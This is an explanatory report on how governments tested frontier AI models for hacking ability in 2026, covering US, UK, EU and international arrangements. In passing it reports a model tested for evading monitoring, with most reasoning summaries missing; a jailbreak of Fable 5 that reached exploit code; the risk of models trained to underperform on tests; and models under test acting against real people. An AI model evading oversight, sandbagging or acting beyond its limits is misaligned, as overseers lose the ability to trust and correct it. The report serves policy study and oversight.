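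That kind of check is good evidence that a score is right, but much weaker evidence that the company drew the right conclusion from it. None of these arrangements gives the outside party a vote on release. OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that a company's own threshold can constrain it, because the model's rating led to delays and restrictions that a lower rating might have avoided. However, nobody outside OpenAI can fully check its later decision that the safeguards were sufficient, because the report behind that decision is private.

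Outside testers also depend on the access and time they get. UK AISI, which tests some models before release under agreements with their developers, examined whether Astra could evade monitoring. OpenAI reports that the institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps. On long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing. The institute warned that if summaries were also missing in the released product, this could undermine monitoring that relies on them.

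## Government testing in the United States

CAISI tests commercial AI models for the US government under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second, classified testing system. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models need special handling before release. Companies take part in both systems voluntarily. But ten days after the order, the government used export controls, which are separate from both systems, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models.

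### CAISI's agreements with five companies

OpenAI and Anthropic made their agreements in August 2024, and CAISI, then called US AISI, tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year. NIST announced the agreements with the other three companies on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

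Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers could use intelligence agencies' knowledge of real attacks, which a company's own testers usually can't use.

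Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The results therefore show what someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards or stealing its files.

NIST's announcement gives few of the terms. It leaves out how long CAISI has to test a model, how much of the model's reasoning CAISI can see, and whether a company can object to what CAISI publishes. All three affect how much weight a result deserves, as UK AISI's incomplete monitoring tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

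Much of CAISI's work stays private. US AISI published detailed results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, but in June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cites another outlet's unnamed sources for this. The assessments of Chinese models that CAISI has published in 2026 include some scores for American models for comparison. Readers can therefore see GPT-5.5's ExploitBench score, but they rarely learn what CAISI found in its pre-release tests of American models.

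### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The third section of Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it. It made three officials responsible: the heads of the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI, the part of NIST that has done more than 40 evaluations.

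The classified test is a "benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director must determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others. The wording most directly concerns the threshold, but it can naturally be read as also letting the NSA director decide whether each model meets it. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

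The order does not describe the threshold, so it gives the NSA director less guidance than OpenAI's definition of its Critical level would. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will receive it early. The 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may be well before it reaches the public. The order sets no length for the period when only trusted partners have the model and no rule for ending it.

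The original draft asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico. Thirty days is enough to run many tests but not to create a new range like Zero Energy, which took UK AISI and its partners five months to build. The government will therefore depend on tests it has already prepared, while developers release new models every few weeks.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order, because he would have needed either an existing law, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the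 order still sets up what a mandatory system would need most, a government benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part and no procedure for a model the government considers too dangerous to release. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA director would have no appeal under it.

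### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was the public version of the model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. The US government and UK AISI were among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around those safeguards, according to Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Officials told Politico that they then spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National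 Cyber Director Sean Cairncross both spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Anthropic did not withdraw it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive using its export control powers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

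The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned from Amazon's report that Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

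If those tests are right, the method gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic says it had set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak could get past them and still reach only harmless material. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. A bypass demonstrated on an easy task might also work on a harder one, and the government had to decide before anyone had established how widely this one worked.

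A senior administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Cai and Haslett's sources said officials had come to doubt that the safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost access for at least two weeks because of a flaw in the safeguards of Fable 5, which most of them did not need for their defensive work.

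To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the withdrawal, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would provide staff and computing power for government tests, report serious jailbreaks quickly and take part in the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order set up.

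The dispute was about a safeguard, but the benchmark in Trump's order measures capability. Even if the NSA had already finished it, officials could not have used a score to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic says that companies and governments have no agreed standard for judging a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion because it adds little to existing tools. With such a standard, officials and Anthropic could still have disagreed about the score, but they would have been using the same criteria.

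### The legal basis

Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country. Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this is a strained basis for the directive. Someone with access to a model has at most potential access to answers the model has not yet generated, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as releasing technology.

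The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. However, the category covering a model's files was to come from a Biden-era rule, which the same bureau rescinded in May 2025. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

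### A framework the public cannot read

The order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been finished on time, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

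Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art", and it excludes open models.

That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the purpose of testing before release, because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. It makes more sense if open models stay well behind the most capable closed ones, because the government will then have seen similar abilities in a closed model first.

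Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that a coalition from both left and right had called for the framework's release and that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued federal agencies for the records. The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages. The writer Gary Marcus, who saw them, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

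In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described a letter in which the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the more important records, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy. The office withheld all 30 of these records and cited national security, according to Reed (2026) in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*.

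### Whether this is licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published the full argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the steps amount to a licensing system only when taken together. The government now decides what standard a strong model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request.

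Conner's main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. The company wrote that the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

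Some critics who usually oppose AI regulation describe the arrangement in similar terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the June order was really establishing involuntary preapproval under rules that nobody knows.

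The administration describes its framework as voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The administration says the June directive was a response to how one company, Anthropic, handled a specific security concern, and that officials had asked the company to act voluntarily before compelling it. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

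The administration has a good legal case that it does not require licences. A licence is permission that a company must have before it can release a product, and Anthropic released Fable 5 without one. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in response to a request, not a legal requirement. Both events happened before officials finished the framework, so they are limited evidence of how it works now.

Conner's argument is stronger in practice. The officials say they asked Anthropic to withdraw a model and, when it did not, the government forced it to within about a day. OpenAI had good reason to remember this two weeks later. CyberScoop reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". A product that needs approval before it can return to the market is close to a licensed one. It is not known whether the government would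 use the same force against a company that only declined to submit a model for testing.

A formal licensing system might give companies more protection. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of licensing because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

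Those limits are meant to prevent favouritism as well as mistakes. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other, or holds back one company's model while letting a rival's go ahead. Both cases are hypothetical, but the Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Without published rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

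### Secret and public tests

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Models can memorise published tasks, as may have happened with ExploitBench. A developer that knew the tasks could also train a model to do well on them, or badly enough to stay below the threshold. A realistic test may also contain unpatched flaws or reveal what the NSA knows about other countries' methods, either of which could help attackers.

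Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to correct. Published hacking tests have contained impossible tasks, faulty network settings and marking software that models could fool. Outsiders can take these problems into account because the testers disclosed them. A classified benchmark probably has similar faults, since the tests of every group that publishes in detail have had them, but only staff with security clearance can look for them. If the NSA director sets a threshold using a test with a margin of error of several points, a company whose model scores near the threshold cannot tell whether it crossed by chance.

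The case for publication is strongest for the rules, because an attacker gains little from knowing roughly how capable a model must be to be covered, how long a review lasts or how the government picks trusted partners. UK AISI takes this approach with The Last Ones, keeping the range private but publishing enough about its design and results for outsiders to question the conclusions.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would divide the US system in a similar way. Officials would keep the detailed hacking tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on either computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the government might review their model. A capability screen would be more accurate, but developers could aim to score just below its threshold. Neither screen would have to decide the final designation, so a rough one might be good enough.

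Companies outside the August meeting are at a disadvantage because the review rules are secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours large companies because they have read the rules. Few small developers are likely to build a model near the threshold soon, so the secrecy may do them only modest harm for now. It does more harm to a company that wants early access for its security work and doesn't know how to qualify. Industry sources also told Semafor that companies might not volunteer for a review they know so little about, which would leave the government with fewer models to test.

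Conner's Lawfare article says it is unclear whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the framework evidently did not prevent sharing in that case. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI needed the US government's permission.

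## Government testing in Britain, elsewhere and across borders

UK AISI has published results from hacking tests since 2024, but it has no legal right of access to the models it tests. The European Union has put testing duties and powers of access into law. Both belong to an international network that has agreed on some ways of testing models. Joint results on how well particular models hack have come mainly from Britain and the United States.

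### UK AISI's place in government

The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed cyberattacks alongside chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse.

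In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. By October, UK AISI had more than a hundred technical experts, the AI minister said in a speech at Imperial College London (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

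The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Broadly, UK AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC tells organisations how to protect themselves. The two also work together. The NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy, and a minister told the House of Lords that the two had published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

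Test results can reach the public quickly. On 15 April 2026, the week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, UK ministers cited UK AISI's findings in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). They warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise.

### Access that depends on goodwill

UK AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan's (2025) answer to a parliamentary question. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

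The arrangement also depends on the US government, because most of the developers are American. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

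A government that gets a strong model first can use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems before others have it. Britain has the same reason to want early access, and a rule that puts American systems first leaves British ones exposed for longer.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. Britain's access may therefore have become unreliable before the White House's request was public.

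On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter.

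The lasting damage seems small, since UK AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra a month later. But developers release new models every few weeks, so 17 days is long enough to miss a launch. Testers can still warn defenders after a launch, but by then they can't affect the decision to release.

This was also the second time in four months that the US government had restricted foreign access to American models. The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested the directive might be an early sign of governments treating AI development as a security matter. The September request supports that interpretation.

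### Whether UK AISI should have legal powers

In reply to a question about whether the British government would make testing before release mandatory, Clark, then a technology minister, said in July 2025 that it would bring forward AI legislation (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). No bill had followed a year later, when UK AISI had its own incident, in which models under test acted against real people and organisations. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan then defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation.

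Several groups have called for a law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel developers to provide models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator with enforcement powers. However, the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and a law that dealt with all of these could still leave UK AISI without a right to test models for hacking ability.

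The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) points out that UK AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model and to stop its release.

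A right of access would have helped in September, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to weigh a British legal duty against an American request, but it would not have guaranteed access. The committee notes that the most advanced models mostly come from companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but a developer might then release the model there later. If the US government used export controls instead of a request, the developer could not obey both governments.

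It would also be hard to secure by law everything that UK AISI now gets by agreement. The institute has received versions of models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which a company has to prepare specially. A company that feared its tester might block a release could do only the minimum the law required. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a separate regulator would hold the power to intervene.

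Mandatory incident reporting looks easier to achieve, since it doesn't require a company to hand over a model. The committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting for AI incidents as one of the ten gaps it identified. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as hospitals and energy suppliers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report an attack by an escaped AI model, but the model's developer might not have to.

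In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed further laws. In October Narayan had promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

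Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should depend less on seeing models early. It could help British testing firms grow, set requirements for the firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and do more research on how to verify what AI systems are doing. Several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. This work would keep the institute useful if its access failed again, but it would not replace that access, because even with good software, testers can't find out what a model can do if they don't have the model.

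### The European Union's legal route

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the models against theft.

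The Act gives little detail about hacking. More detail is in a code of practice published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code names cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must examine, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that level and, with some exceptions, brings in independent evaluators. It sends the AI Office a report on the model when it puts the model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

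The companies still set their own risk levels under the code, as they do under their own frameworks, but under the code an official can read their reasoning and challenge it.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, or within two if the breach seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before it connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face, and it disclosed the connection a day later. A five-day deadline would not have led to an earlier report, though a duty to investigate warnings might have.

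The AI Office has much broader powers than UK AISI. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could use these enforcement powers from August 2026, a year after the duties began.

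These powers don't provide early access, because they concern models on the EU market and the report required by the code is due around the time customers get the model. A developer that gives a restricted model only to partners outside the EU may have no obligations to the AI Office for that model. UK AISI has repeatedly tested models before their release, although it has no power to demand anything from developers. A British law copied from the European one would strengthen UK AISI's position after a launch, but the institute would still need developers' cooperation to test models early.

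### What governments have produced together

Cooperation between governments has taken several forms, and only some of it has involved testing a model.

| Date | Joint work | Participants | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | UK, US | Results |
| July 2025 | Agentic testing exercise | International network of institutes | Mainly methods |
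| May 2026 | Agreement between institutes | UK, Australia | A commitment to share methods and research |
| June 2026 | Five Eyes statement | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | A warning and advice |
| June 2026 | Joint statement on AI safety and security | UK, Germany | A statement of intent |
| July 2026 | Best-practice document | International network of institutes | Methods |
| July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3 | UK, US | Results |
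| 2027 (planned) | Manchester Compact | G20 | Proposed principles |

The results in this table all come from Britain and the United States. The two countries' institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and access to models, according to UK AISI. The agreement with Australia is narrower, covering best practice and research findings. Sharing a model or an unpublished score is harder than sharing a method, because the developer has to trust both governments, and a leaked result could help attackers.

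### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members.

The network has continued despite sharp differences between its members. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports, citing the head of South Korea's institute, that the members agreed in July 2025 to keep working together although their national policies were diverging. After Britain and the US dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, some members blocked a proposal to rename the network. It took its new name that December at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became its coordinator. CAISI, which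 hosted the meeting, wrote afterwards that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The new name describes the work more accurately. Members' joint testing exercise of July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats involving AI agents. UK AISI says the purpose was to improve test methods. Such an exercise can show whether two institutes would get the same score from the same model, but not whether a new model is dangerous.

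In July 2026 NAAIMES members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as mainly for outside evaluators. The document covers how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs, find errors, and make results comparable, including by using the same settings when a model runs.

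A model's measured time horizon on hacking tasks depends heavily on test settings such as the token limit. If one country's institute used a low limit and another's used a high one, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. Institutes would therefore benefit from agreeing on settings, or at least on reporting them, even if they never share a score.

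Three national institutes published papers on related questions. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. For hacking, the two kinds of test can give very different results, because a product's instructions and filters can block attacks that the model could otherwise carry out.

Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, including datasets for cyber tests, much as UK AISI does with The Last Ones. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. They can then start with a light test and go further only if it finds something. This would suit a small institute, which is unlikely to have time to build a range like Zero Energy.

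All three papers cover testing methods, and none depends on access to a restricted model. The network plans to work next on best practice for testing AI agents. The July 2026 document covers automated tests, while some of the strongest evidence about GPT-6 Astra came from long trials supervised by experts.

In China, a university and a research laboratory produced the published hacking tests AgentCyberRange and PACEbench. China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If it does, two groups of countries could develop separate testing methods whose results would be hard to compare.

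### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, which share intelligence. On 22 June 2026 the leaders of their cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page statement to business leaders. The agency leaders expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

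The agencies gave no test results and named no model. Their advice, which they acknowledged was familiar, was to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse the response to a breach. They also urged organisations to use AI to find flaws in their own software and watch for unusual activity.

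The statement is good evidence that the agencies were worried, but weak evidence of what models could do, because readers can't check the basis for the warning. The signatories do have access to intelligence that public testers lack, and one of them heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate. Much of the advice would be worth following even if the agencies had overestimated the models, because it also protects against human attackers.

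Allied governments were far apart on access. When the five countries' agencies urged defenders to adopt AI, no customer in any of those countries could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because of the US directive issued ten days earlier.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four principles:

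- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main concern is AI that could improve itself without human direction. He has also said that the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work. UK AISI told him in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

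The second and third principles would matter most for hacking tests. They correspond to two of the gaps the Commons business committee found in British law. If G20 members put them into practice, UK AISI's access would rest on a US government commitment as well as companies' goodwill, and a request like the one in September would be harder to justify. But the published outline leaves open who would count as an independent expert, when they would see a model, and what would happen if a company refused.

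The G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which belongs to the International Network. An agreement that included China would cover the home governments of most leading developers, which neither British law nor the network can do. It would also be harder to reach, and officials may have to keep the text vague to get signatures. The network's history suggests that governments with different policies can agree more easily on how to measure a model than on who may see it.

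UK AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continues, it will grow nearly sixfold in the year before the Manchester summit. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may have to introduce safeguards before then.

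## How far openly released models lag behind

Restricting access to a model such as Mythos 5 loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things, because attackers can use the open model without its safeguards. UK AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Most estimates of the lag in hacking ability are between four and seven months.

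*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already closed the gap. Tests published in July did not support this for the strongest models. By December, an open model had matched Mythos 5 on some simulated attacks.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In a July 2026 study, UK AISI matched each open model to the closed model it performed most like and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels of the institute's short tasks. Both closed models had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

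Both models were further behind on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the network, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task.

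Using its own tests, CAISI also estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months. On its combined scale, CAISI rated the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models, scoring 39.3% on CTF-Archive against 70.5% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score at 32% from a subset of the challenges.

CAISI's report also gives a reason to be careful with developers' own figures. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that it could not have seen in training.

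GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in which CAISI stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, also saw no refusals on offensive hacking tasks. The refusals seem to depend on how malicious a request sounds, so an attacker could often avoid them without modifying the model.

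### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's files by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released a preliminary assessment on 23 July. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
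| ExploitBench flaws used to run the model's own code, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reports the 76% figure in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the assessment doesn't name the American models. They probably included some released only weeks before Kimi K3, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both scored well below 76% in CAISI's tests. Small differences on ExploitBench deserve little weight, because GLM-5.2 scored about three points higher in the joint assessment than in CAISI's own report, a gap larger than CAISI's stated margin of 0.9 points.

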